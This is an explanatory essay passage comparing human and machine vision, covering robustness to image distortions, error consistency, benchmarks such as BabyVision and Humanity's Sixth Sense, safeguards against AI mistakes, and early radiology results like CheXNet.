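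The benefit carried over poorly to other distortions. Uniform noise adds a random amount to the brightness of each pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. The researchers then trained networks on every type of picture in the experiment except one of these two kinds of noise. These networks did well on all eight types they had trained on but were only 11% to 14% accurate on the noise left out. Guessing would yield 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

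This experiment shows that a carmaker could be badly wrong to expect a network that copes with one kind of camera noise to cope with a similar-looking kind, as a person would. However, the networks had learned from only about a fifth of ImageNet, and later work found training methods that helped more with distortions not seen in training. Networks trained with random cropping, colour changes and blur did unusually well on uniform noise, which their training had not included.

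### How larger training sets narrowed the gap

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. They collected 85,120 answers from the people, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds.

The best networks exceeded human accuracy on 12 of the 17 sets, including those with noise, low contrast and rotation. People were still more accurate on the other five: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures whose shape and texture conflicted.

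The amount of training data made the most difference. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million images and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million, both beat people on average across the 17 sets. CLIP, trained on 400 million, came close to the human average. Learning without labels made little difference by itself. Adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to ordinary distortions, and stronger training made this worse. Turning a picture by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%.

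Some of the improvement may come from having seen similar images in training, as may also be true of CLIP's scores on the ImageNet variants. However, Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP was unlikely to have seen many of the more artificial distortions.

### Unusual poses and viewing time

The 200-millisecond limit makes the comparison fairer to a network that passes signals in only one direction, but it may also have lowered the human scores. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tests this with objects turned to angles at which people rarely see them. The unusual poses misled the networks but did not reduce the accuracy of people with unlimited time. When people saw the picture for 150 milliseconds, followed by a mask, their accuracy fell substantially, and at 40 milliseconds it fell to the level of the networks. Most of the vision-language models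 tested were also less robust than people with unlimited time.

People seem to use the extra time to work out what an unfamiliar view shows. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites a 1985 experiment by Pierre Jolicoeur in which people took steadily longer to recognise an everyday object the further it was rotated from upright. This may be because signals travel back and forth between visual areas until the person recognises the object. A standard network does the same amount of computation for every picture, so a longer look would not help it. Collecting more training photographs of unusual poses is also difficult, because such poses are by definition rare.

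The right time limit depends on the purpose of the comparison. A limit of 200 milliseconds is sensible for testing whether a network works like the first rapid stage of human vision. A test of whether a network can replace a person should give the person as long as the job allows, which may be minutes for a radiologist but less than a second for a driver when a child runs into the road. The 2021 results therefore don't show that networks had caught up with people who have more time to look.

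### Six distortions made to be unfamiliar

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, addressed the problems of familiarity and viewing time together. They wanted distortions that would be new even to networks trained on LAION's web images, so they made six that rarely occur anywhere:

- **Mosaic** divides the picture into tiles and replaces each with another photograph of similar average colour.
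- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments in the original colours.
- **Glitched** shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares of the picture much lighter or darker.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** scatters small patches of other photographs over it.

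The researchers applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and fruit, producing more than 130,000 test pictures. They tested 58 networks and two commercial vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen students each gave 600 answers, for a total of 11,400. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, had another 2 seconds to click on a class, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

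Li and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that the distortions were new to the networks. When they searched LAION for the distortions in the older ImageNet-C test, they easily found similar pictures, which shows that a replacement was needed. They also used a CLIP network to convert the pictures into lists of numbers and measured how far each test set was from LAION as a whole. The distance was about 70 for the new test and 40 for ImageNet-C. Networks also did much worse on the new test than on ImageNet-C.

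The last point is weak evidence that the pictures were unfamiliar, because the researchers chose the strengths so that either people or a standard vision transformer would be guessing at the highest level, and a picture can be hard to recognize without being unfamiliar. The distance measure is better evidence, but it shows only that such pictures are less typical of the web. The code for the glitch effect was inspired by software that anyone can download, so similar pictures may already be online. It is reasonable to believe that the networks were trained on very few pictures like these, but not that they were trained on none.

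The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. The best person and best network differ from row to row. The network scores come from the 16 networks that the researchers report in detail.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
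| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best networks easily beat the best people on the last three distortions. The first three are close to ties, since each person saw only about 300 pictures per distortion, which leaves a margin of error of around five points. At the highest strength of vertical lines, the best person beat every network.

No network was best at everything. EVA-G, a large transformer, had the highest overall score at 67.5%. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, and the average person 47.0%. However, EVA-G did no better than the average person on mosaic and glitched pictures.

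The choice of network also mattered far more on LAION-C than on ImageNet. A modern version of ResNet-50 scored 81.2% on ImageNet and 19.9% on LAION-C, while EVA02-L, a relative of EVA-G, scored 90.1% and 66.8%. The gap between them was about 9 points on ImageNet and 47 on LAION-C.

To test whether scores were low because the distortions had destroyed the information needed to recognise the objects, the researchers trained a large transformer further on 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The pictures therefore contained enough information for a network to identify most of them. They may not contain enough for a person, because the retrained network probably used cues that people don't. The result is consistent with the 2018 experiments, in which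 networks performed well on a distortion after training on it.

This is good evidence that networks don't always fail when conditions change. The best of them handled distortions they had probably hardly ever seen, and having longer to look did not let people outperform them. But some of what the pictures showed may have been familiar. At the highest strength, stickers covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some networks succeeded by using the background still visible between the stickers. Since the photographs came from ImageNet, that background could be the same kind of shortcut as the grass behind the cows.

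### Why networks can win here and still fail on silhouettes

These results seem to conflict with the 2026 silhouette study by Kato, He and colleagues, in which every network did worse than people when an object's outline was the only cue. Both findings can be true because the tests remove different cues. A solid black silhouette removes colour, texture and inner detail, leaving only the overall shape. Stickers and geometric shapes hide most of the overall shape but leave small areas of the original picture intact. The luminance checkerboard changes the brightness of each square but keeps much of the detail inside it.

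The results within LAION-C show a similar pattern. People kept up with networks on mosaic and vertical lines, which destroy fine detail but keep the rough layout of the picture. Networks led by the most where fine detail survived. The 2021 results mostly agree. People beat networks on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and blurred pictures, all of which lack the surface detail of a photograph. One exception is photographs repainted in the style of a painting. These also lose their original texture, but the best networks beat people on them.

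This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing experiments that used different networks and pictures. A direct test would remove outline and detail separately from the same photographs and show the results to the same people and networks. Until then, an operator can ask which cues a likely fault would remove. Mud spots on a lens resemble stickers, and a figure against a low sun resembles a silhouette, so a network's success with one is weak evidence that it will handle the other.

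### Measuring whether errors coincide

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on the same pictures or on different ones. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a way to measure this in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). They count how often the observers are either both right or both wrong, then correct for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

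This quantity, called error consistency, is 1 if the observers err on exactly the same pictures and 0 if their errors are independent.

Suppose a person and a network are each right on 90% of pictures. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 90% of pictures, then:

k = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

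They disagree on the remaining 10%. Because they are equally accurate, each is wrong alone on 5%. Both are wrong on another 5%, which is five times as many shared errors as chance would produce.

The table shows how k affects a person and a network who are each 90% accurate.

| k | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Network's error rate where the person is right | Network's error rate where the person is wrong |
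|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.44 | 5% | 10% | 5.6% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A low k is useful when a person and a network check each other. If there are only two possible labels and a supervisor reviews every disagreement, the only errors missed are those that both make. When each mislabels 10% of pictures, both are wrong on 1% of pictures if their errors are independent and on 10% if their errors coincide completely. Independent errors require more reviewing, however, because they produce disagreements on 18% of pictures.

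A low k also makes the network's mistakes harder to predict. When k is 0.44, the network is about nine times as likely to get a picture wrong if a person gets it wrong than if the person gets it right, so a user has reason to be more careful with pictures that look difficult. When k is 0, the network's error rate is 10% on both kinds of picture, and how difficult a picture looks to the user doesn't help predict whether the network will get it wrong.

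### Accurate networks with unlike errors

In the 2021 experiments, most networks' errors coincided with one another's much more than with people's, even when the networks differed in design. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks trained on similar photographs learn the same shortcuts. They found that the errors of two networks with the same design but different training pictures coincided less than those of two networks with different designs but the same training pictures. A second network may therefore be a weaker check than a person, especially if both networks learned from the same photographs.

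More accurate networks made errors more like people's on the five test sets where people still outperformed networks, but not on the other 12. CLIP did particularly well on those five. Noisy Student had the highest average accuracy of all 52 networks but one of the ten lowest scores for error consistency with people.

Li and colleagues found much the same on LAION-C four years later. Error consistency between networks and people did not exceed about 0.45, similar to the range for older networks. The researchers concluded that networks had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But each participant saw different pictures, so they could not calculate how consistent people were with one another.

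High accuracy can also cause a low k. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that as a network's accuracy approaches 100%, its error consistency with people must approach 0. Suppose a person is right on 60% of pictures and a network on 98%. Even if the person also fails on every picture the network gets wrong, they agree on only 62%. The agreement expected by chance is 59.6%, so the highest possible k is about 0.06. On the luminance checkerboard, where the best network scored 98.6%, a low k would therefore reveal very little about how the network sees. The comparison is more informative where people and networks have similar accuracy, as on mosaics.

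The conclusion of the argument from likeness, that networks stay reliable in new conditions, now holds for the best networks under many distortions. But these networks make different errors from people, which suggests that they became reliable in a different way. Human performance is therefore still a poor guide to where they will fail next.

### Ranking distortions by how hard people find them

Another weakness of comparing errors is that the strengths of different distortions aren't comparable. A blur of 5, for example, can't be matched to a contrast of 5%. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks distortions by their effect on people, using 14 of the 17 sets of pictures from the 2021 study.

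They first converted each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches out differences near 100%. They then measured how far each distortion moved people from their usual performance:

difficulty score = (mean for distorted pictures − mean for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures

On undistorted pictures the mean was 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If a distortion lowers people's accuracy to 70%, the converted value is 0.85 and the score is (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6. At 50% accuracy, the score is about −7.6. Blurred and noisy pictures can therefore be compared on the same scale.

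The scores divided the pictures into four groups. People found the easiest group about as easy as undistorted pictures, and the next two contained moderate and severe distortions. The last contained distortions so strong that people were guessing, and Xu and colleagues left these out when comparing networks with people. This is sensible, because disagreement about a picture in which nobody can see anything doesn't show that two observers see differently.

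They then tested 31 networks. Their measure of agreement combined error consistency with how often two observers gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For each distortion, they divided a network's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another, so a ratio of 1 would mean the network agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another.

| Type of network | Moderate distortions | Severe distortions |
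|---|---|---|
| Trained on images and text | Among the most human-like | Among the most human-like |
| Convolutional | Among the most human-like | Least human-like |
| Vision transformer, images only | Least human-like | Among the most human-like |

This reversal means that a network whose errors look human in light fog may not make human-like errors in thick fog. Pooling all the distortion strengths would have hidden the reversal. The comparison does not isolate the effect of design, though, because the networks trained on text had also learned from different pictures.

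Overall, people agreed with one another much more than any network agreed with them. One person's misreading of a picture predicted another person's misreading better than it predicted any network's. The difference was smaller on the second measure. With moderate distortions, several networks shared people's wrong answers almost as often as other people did, so some pictures mislead people and networks in the same way.

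People also differ from one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and networks group visual elements into wholes, reports an average error consistency of 0.489 among ten people, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. "Human-like" therefore describes a wide range of behaviour, and one engineer's sense of which pictures are difficult may not match another's. Xu and colleagues also found that people agreed less as distortions became more severe. Human intuition is thus least dependable for predicting errors on the most distorted pictures, even when another person makes them.

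### Concentrated errors and sudden failures

Networks and people also differ in which labels they confuse. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) reanalysed the 2018 data to look for confusions that were more common in one direction, such as calling cats dogs more often than dogs cats. People showed some imbalance in more pairs of classes than networks did (71% compared with 54%), but their average imbalance was smaller (4.2 percentage points compared with 14.1). The average is more informative, because the share of pairs counts even the tiniest difference.

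People make many kinds of small confusions, while a network tends to put many different objects into a few classes, as ResNet-152 did with bottles. Training on noise reduced the size of the imbalances to about the human level or below, but did not spread them over as many pairs as in people. Concentrated errors can be easy for an operator to notice because they cause a sudden increase in a single answer. If a wildlife camera reports 300 foxes on a foggy night, something is probably wrong with the pictures.

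*Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026), by the same researchers, examined how performance breaks down. They used each observer's pattern of confusions to estimate how much information its answers carried about the picture and how this traded off against errors. The trade-off changed smoothly in people but more abruptly in most families of networks, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. CLIP was about as accurate as people, but its trade-off changed more abruptly. BagNets, the networks limited to small squares, scored about 29 times as high as people on the measure of abruptness. Vision transformers did not differ reliably from people.

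The measure is indirect, inferred from confusions using a mathematical model, and the researchers found that its relation to the fall in accuracy depended on the type of distortion. But it still gives a reason not to extrapolate from mild conditions. A network that loses two points of accuracy in light fog and another two in moderate fog could fail almost completely in thick fog. Testers can guard against this by measuring accuracy at several strengths of distortion, up to the worst that the system is likely to meet.

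## Whether success on hard tasks predicts success on easy ones

Testers can measure a network's accuracy at several strengths of fog, but they can't test it on every task it might be given. People infer how a system will do on untested tasks from what they have already seen it do. Someone who reads medical scans for a living can surely trace a line through a maze, so no hospital would test for that. A network that reads scans may not be able to, though people are tempted to assume it can.

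### Why the inference works for people

The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) argues that although a law student's bar exam score is a reasonable basis for predicting competence, a benchmark score measures performance on the benchmark's tasks, not general intelligence.

In people, success on hard tasks predicts success on easy ones partly because abilities develop in a common order. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that infants can tell shapes apart, follow moving objects and judge depth within their first months, so medical students already have these abilities. Another reason is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

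The model that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNetV2, in which someone with skill s succeeds at a task of difficulty d with probability Φ(s − d), makes the reasoning explicit. Suppose a doctor is right about half the time on scans with a difficulty of 2. The doctor's skill must then be 2, because Φ(0) is 50%. If a maze has a difficulty of −1, then:

probability of solving the maze = Φ(2 − (−1)) = Φ(3) = 99.9%

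The doctor's record on hard scans is therefore enough to predict success on the maze. But the calculation assumes that one number describes skill at both tasks, and that difficulties measured on people apply to any person or machine doing the task. If mazes had a difficulty of 3 for a network with the same record on scans, it would solve only Φ(−1), or 16%, of them. Nothing in a network's training requires it to master simple visual skills before it can learn difficult ones.

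### Puzzles from children's books

Chen and colleagues built BabyVision, released in January 2026, to test visual skills that people acquire early. They took about 100 example pictures from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, searched the web for similar pictures, and wrote questions about them. Two experts had to agree on each answer. BabyVision has 388 questions of 22 kinds, and answering them takes very little language or knowledge.

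Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best of the 11 leading models in the main comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three attempts. The table shows some of the tasks, ordered by the adults' scores.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a cube to its unfolded surface | 77.8% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| Find identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
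| Follow tangled lines to their ends | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Count the blocks in a stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

The adults found unfolding a cube the hardest of the 22 tasks and made no mistakes when counting blocks. Both models were more than twice as accurate at unfolding cubes as at counting blocks. Gemini had the higher overall score but did much worse than the other model at following tangled lines.

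Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about pictures in 30 subjects. A person with that score could solve a maze. But MMMU is a doubtful test of sight, because earlier researchers found that a model could score 42.9% on it without seeing the pictures. Success on a hard test may therefore not predict success on an easy one, because a system can pass the hard test without using the ability that people would need for it.

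The comparison with children has attracted the most attention but is the weakest part of the study. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the three-year-olds scored about 40%, the six-year-olds about 65% and the twelve-year-olds about 88%. Gemini scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds. Most of the other models scored lower than the three-year-olds.

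With only 20 questions, a model that could solve 45% of such puzzles would often score 35% or 55% by chance. Chen and colleagues also write that even three-year-olds can solve these tasks "effortlessly", which is hard to reconcile with a score of 40%. The comparison with adults is much more reliable, because it used all 388 questions and the gap was 44 points.

Six months later, in July 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had a listed score of 76.3%, which narrowed the gap between the best model and the adults by about 60%. Developers' self-reported scores can reflect favourable settings, and developers can also train on similar puzzles. Chen and colleagues trained a small open model on 1,400 practice questions, which raised its score from 13.1% to 17.9%. A large company could train on far more. Testing models on a different set of tasks that people find easy would be a good way to find out whether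 they had improved at seeing in general or mainly at puzzles like these.

### Reading what a scene implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced such a test. Researchers at the companies Scale AI and Elorian wrote 522 questions about photographs and short videos. The answers are never directly visible, but any attentive adult should be able to infer them. Some questions ask whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why a man has stopped running after a bus.

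Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples that three leading models got wrong on all three attempts. In one, the models had to say which way the wind was blowing a striped flag on a pole. It was blowing towards the camera, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered right to left. In another, all three said a library shelf had too little space for two more white books, although there were gaps.

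Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. Of the 25 models in the study, GPT-6 Astra did best with 53.6%, and most scored below 40%. Without the pictures and videos, Astra scored 6.6%, so guessing from the wording explains little of its success. By late October, Gemini 4 Argon was slightly ahead on Scale Labs' leaderboard at 55.4%, but the margin of error is about four points, so the two are effectively level.

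The same leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Argon at 53.2% on the Diamond version of Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are at the frontier of human knowledge. The model is thus about as accurate on questions that nearly no one can answer as on questions that nearly everyone can, which would not be true of any person.

The human score is high partly because reviewers kept only the 15.1% of 3,466 proposed tasks on which they all agreed after three rounds. People would presumably agree less about scenes not selected this way. Some of the marking is also strict. For a landscape painting of a traveller with two dogs, the correct answer was that he had entered from the bottom edge, and "the lower-left side" was marked wrong. Disputes like this are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points, especially since people answered in the same free form as the models.

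The results suggest that much of the progress on BabyVision did not transfer to the new test, Humanity's Sixth Sense. Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3 scored 24.5% and 37.4% on it, although their predecessor is listed at 76.3% on BabyVision. BabyVision mostly tests what is visible, while Humanity's Sixth Sense tests what a scene implies. Still, someone who saw the BabyVision score and reasoned as they would about a person would have expected much higher scores on the new test.

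Models are nevertheless improving quickly at this too. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. These models came out before the test did, so practice on its questions cannot explain the rise. Other gaps have closed even faster. The Decoder noted in its report on BabyVision that the systems of the time scored zero on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Astra has since scored at least 62.7% on it. A list of easy tasks that models fail is therefore likely to be out of date within months, but it has remained difficult to predict from scores on harder tasks which easy task models will fail next.

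### Whether the detail is lost in words

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to a "verbalization bottleneck". In their account, a model turns a picture into something like a verbal description before reasoning about it, and so loses whatever is hard to put into words. An ordinary phrase such as "a red car on a road" can convey the main content of a photograph but not the exact curve of an edge. In one of their examples, Gemini described the route of a tangled line turn by turn and switched to another line where the two crossed.

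Several results fit this account. Models did comparatively well on patterns that follow a rule that can be stated in words. Chen and colleagues also trained the small model on practice questions, using a method that rewarded correct answers and so encouraged longer written reasoning. The model's accuracy rose on most kinds of task but fell slightly on following lines and paths, from 10.8% to 9.6%.

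However, the image network in such a model passes lists of numbers rather than words to the language part, so the detail need not be lost at that point. And if words were the main obstacle, a system that answers by drawing should do much better. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking image generators to mark the answers to 280 of the questions on the pictures. The best generator got 18.3% right and solved none of the mazes. This gives the explanation little support, but doesn't refute it, because generators may also have trouble drawing accurately.

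A second explanation is that models extract too little from the picture in the first place. *VRIQ* (2026), a test of abstract visual reasoning, attributes most failures to limits of perception, even in models with visual tools. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause and put 53% down to misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. Another 41% came from failing to infer something out of view, and only 5% from faulty logic. (These labels involve some judgement, since a wrong answer doesn't come with its cause attached.)

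They also ran some models inside software that let them inspect the material repeatedly. On a subset of 388 tasks, Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3%, though it typically took 72 steps per task. It made fewer errors from missed clues, so the pictures had contained usable detail that the model missed in a single pass. Mistakes about depth, such as treating two objects that overlap in the picture as if they were lined up in space, hardly changed across the four setups (102 before and 101 after). Inspecting a flat picture more closely doesn't restore its missing depth, whereas people judge depth from a photograph easily.

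Lack of practice may also matter. Training on the 1,400 questions nearly doubled the small model's accuracy at completing flat patterns, from 23.3% to 45.0%, so at least some of its failures came from unfamiliarity with the task. This resembles the earlier finding that networks do very well on a distortion after training on it.

A researcher could test the verbal explanation more directly by training a simple classifier on the image network's output. If the classifier could identify where a tangled line ended but the full model could not, the image network must have preserved the detail, and later stages must have lost it or failed to use it.

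If the image network is the problem, a better one could improve many easy tasks at once, which would fit the broad gains from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5. If the problem is lack of practice, developers will instead fix one kind of task at a time, and success on mazes will be a poor predictor of success at counting blocks. The evidence so far suggests that both are happening, so a user still has to test the particular task.

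### How people decide what a machine can do

These mismatches cause harm only if people rely on a system where it is weak. The experiments by Vafa and colleagues, described at the start, suggest that people sometimes do, because they choose which tasks to give a model based on expectations they form from its earlier answers.

A cautious user might give a model only the tasks that people find easy. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined this strategy. The researchers tested several families of language models on tasks including addition, anagrams and science questions, and compared the errors with how difficult people considered each question. Questions that were easy for people were also easier for the models. But even on the easiest questions, users could not count on the models to make no errors, or on people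 to notice the errors. The larger and more heavily trained models also declined fewer questions than earlier ones, and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

The BabyVision scores allow a rough check of the same idea for vision. The adults scored 100% on nine of the 22 kinds of task. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 55.4% on those nine and 46.6% on the other thirteen. Human difficulty was therefore some guide to where the model would do better, but the model was still wrong almost half the time on the tasks that the adults always got right.

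Both language-model studies used systems from 2024 or earlier, and newer models make far fewer mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence, using 544 elementary prompts that researchers at Google wrote in families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

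The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. All five could solve every family if one success in several attempts was enough, so they could solve them, but not reliably. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

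These figures probably overstate how often current models fail on easy tasks in general. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, and only if the failure would surprise people. As with ImageNet-A, selection for failure makes a test look harder than ordinary use. But the distinction between ability and consistency matters in any job that involves repetition. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability of getting every item right is:

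4 items: 0.97⁴ = 88.5%

100 items: 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8%

A person who saw the system count four mugs correctly would probably conclude that it could count mugs, and would stop checking. That conclusion would be reasonable about a person, because someone who can count mugs in one picture can almost always count them in the next.

### Confidence as a warning

Mistakes on easy tasks would do less damage if the system indicated when it was unsure. *WorldVQA* (2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tests whether models can name the specific thing in a picture, from common objects to rare ones. It also found that models overestimated their own accuracy when asked how confident they were. A user who checked only the answers a model flagged as doubtful would miss many errors.

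People give better warnings, but not very reliable ones. In Guo and colleagues' study, the human participants also rated their confidence. They were right on 94.1% of the 459 tasks they felt sure about and 85.7% of the 63 they were unsure about, so an unsure answer was more than twice as likely to be wrong. But about 27 of their 36 mistakes came on tasks they felt sure about, so asking them to flag their doubts would have caught only a quarter of their errors.

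### Safeguards for unfamiliar mistakes

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that the safeguards people have built over centuries against human error work because human mistakes are fairly predictable. Casinos rotate their dealers because tired people make mistakes, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, make more of them when tired, and often show signs of uncertainty. Schneier and Sanders think language models' errors lack these patterns, since a model may fail on a simple question as readily as on a hard one and sound just as confident. They recommend both training models to make more human-like mistakes and designing new safeguards for the mistakes models make now.

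They suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways, which a person would find intolerable, and combining the answers. As with votes among labellers, this works best when the errors are independent. A model that is right 97% of the time on a single attempt would then be right 99.7% of the time if the majority of three answers were used.

This would help with the inconsistent failures that Kelly and colleagues measured, but not with the striped flag, because each of the three models gave the same wrong answer on every attempt. A second model would not have caught the error either. Guo and colleagues found that when five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. So errors that look random to a person may be very regular across machines. Error consistency is likewise higher between networks than between networks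 and people.

A person would have spotted the wrong wind direction at once. Human review is a good safeguard for tasks like these because the errors are so obvious to people. But reviewing every easy task removes most of the reason for automating it, so operators tend to cut back on review where they feel safest. Reviewing a random sample of the easy cases would reveal a steady error rate with less work, but it would miss failures that are both rare and serious.

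### Whether machines are held to a double standard

Some philosophers object that demands like these treat machines more harshly than people. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan made a well-known version of the complaint in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2018). They wrote about whether machines should have to explain their decisions, but people make the same complaint about reliability. In general form it runs:

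1. People make mistakes and cannot fully explain their decisions.
2. Machines are no worse in these respects than the people they would replace.
3. Whoever does a job should have to meet the same standard.
4. Therefore it is wrong to demand more of machines than of people.

The first premise is well supported. Zerilli and colleagues review evidence that people's accounts of their own reasoning are often unreliable, and suggest that critics of machines overestimate how transparent people are. The confident mistakes in Guo's study are a small example of this. Buckner's complaint that critics compare machines with an idealised human also applies.

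The second premise is harder to defend, because a machine can be no worse than a person on average and still be much harder to predict. Zerilli and colleagues propose that machines should explain themselves as people do, in terms of beliefs and goals, instead of describing their inner workings. Such an explanation often helps predict a person's next mistake. If a doctor missed a fracture because she was looking for pneumonia, a colleague can guess when it might happen again. It is much less clear what belief or goal would explain why a model scores 92.8% on college-level questions and 30% on mazes, or where it will fail next.

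Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency* (2021) that in some situations algorithms should have to meet a higher standard of transparency than people, and they apply the argument to automated transport. Their position requires only that some decisions by algorithms call for a kind of explanation that people do not need from one another, so it doesn't depend on people being transparent.

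The third premise is plausible but ambiguous. It could mean that the same error rate should be acceptable from a person and a machine, which is fair, or that the same evidence should be enough to show that each meets it, which is not. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour and never checks whether the candidate can tell a child from a postbox, because practically everyone who can steer through traffic can do that too. The short test is adequate because the examiner can safely assume so much else about people. If a machine can do much harder things and still misjudge which way a flag is blowing, the examiner would have to test abilities that are normally taken for granted to hold it to the same standard as a person.

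Scale is another reason to hold machines to a higher standard than people. A radiologist's odd blind spot affects that radiologist's patients, and colleagues may notice it, but a network's blind spot is present in every hospital that installed the network. An error rate that is tolerable in one employee may be less tolerable in a system with thousands of copies, because the copies fail together.

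The objectors are right about some cases. Testing takes time, and if a machine makes fewer serious mistakes than people, delaying it causes harm. Suppose a developer has measured the machine's accuracy in all the conditions of use, including the rare ones and the tasks too easy for anyone to think of checking, and it does at least as well as people in all of them. Refusing to use it because its inner workings are obscure would then be a double standard, unless the explanation served another purpose, such as letting a patient challenge a decision. The remaining disagreement about reliability is over whether the testing has covered all those conditions.

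## Reliability in use in medical imaging and camera-only driving

To find out whether a machine does as well as the people it would replace, we have to measure it where people actually use it. Enthusiasts in radiology argued from the design of neural networks, predicting that they would read scans better than doctors. Tesla has claimed that cameras should be enough for driving because people drive by sight.

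### A network that agreed with radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped create AlexNet, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, which is one part of a radiologist's job. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

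The year after the forecast, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) said in *CheXNet* that their network could detect pneumonia in chest X-rays better than practising radiologists. They trained it on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using labels that software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. For the comparison, four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labelled 420 other X-rays from the same collection.

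No independent test had established which of these patients had pneumonia, so the researchers scored each reader against the others with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × X-rays both readers marked / (X-rays the first marked + X-rays the second marked)

If one reader marks 50 X-rays as pneumonia, another marks 40, and 20 are on both lists, F1 is (2 × 20)/(50 + 40), or 0.44. The researchers compared the network with each of the four radiologists and averaged the results. They compared each radiologist with the other three and with the network.

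| Reader | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| CheXNet | 0.435 |
| Radiologist 1 | 0.383 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.356 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.365 |
| Radiologist 4 | 0.442 |

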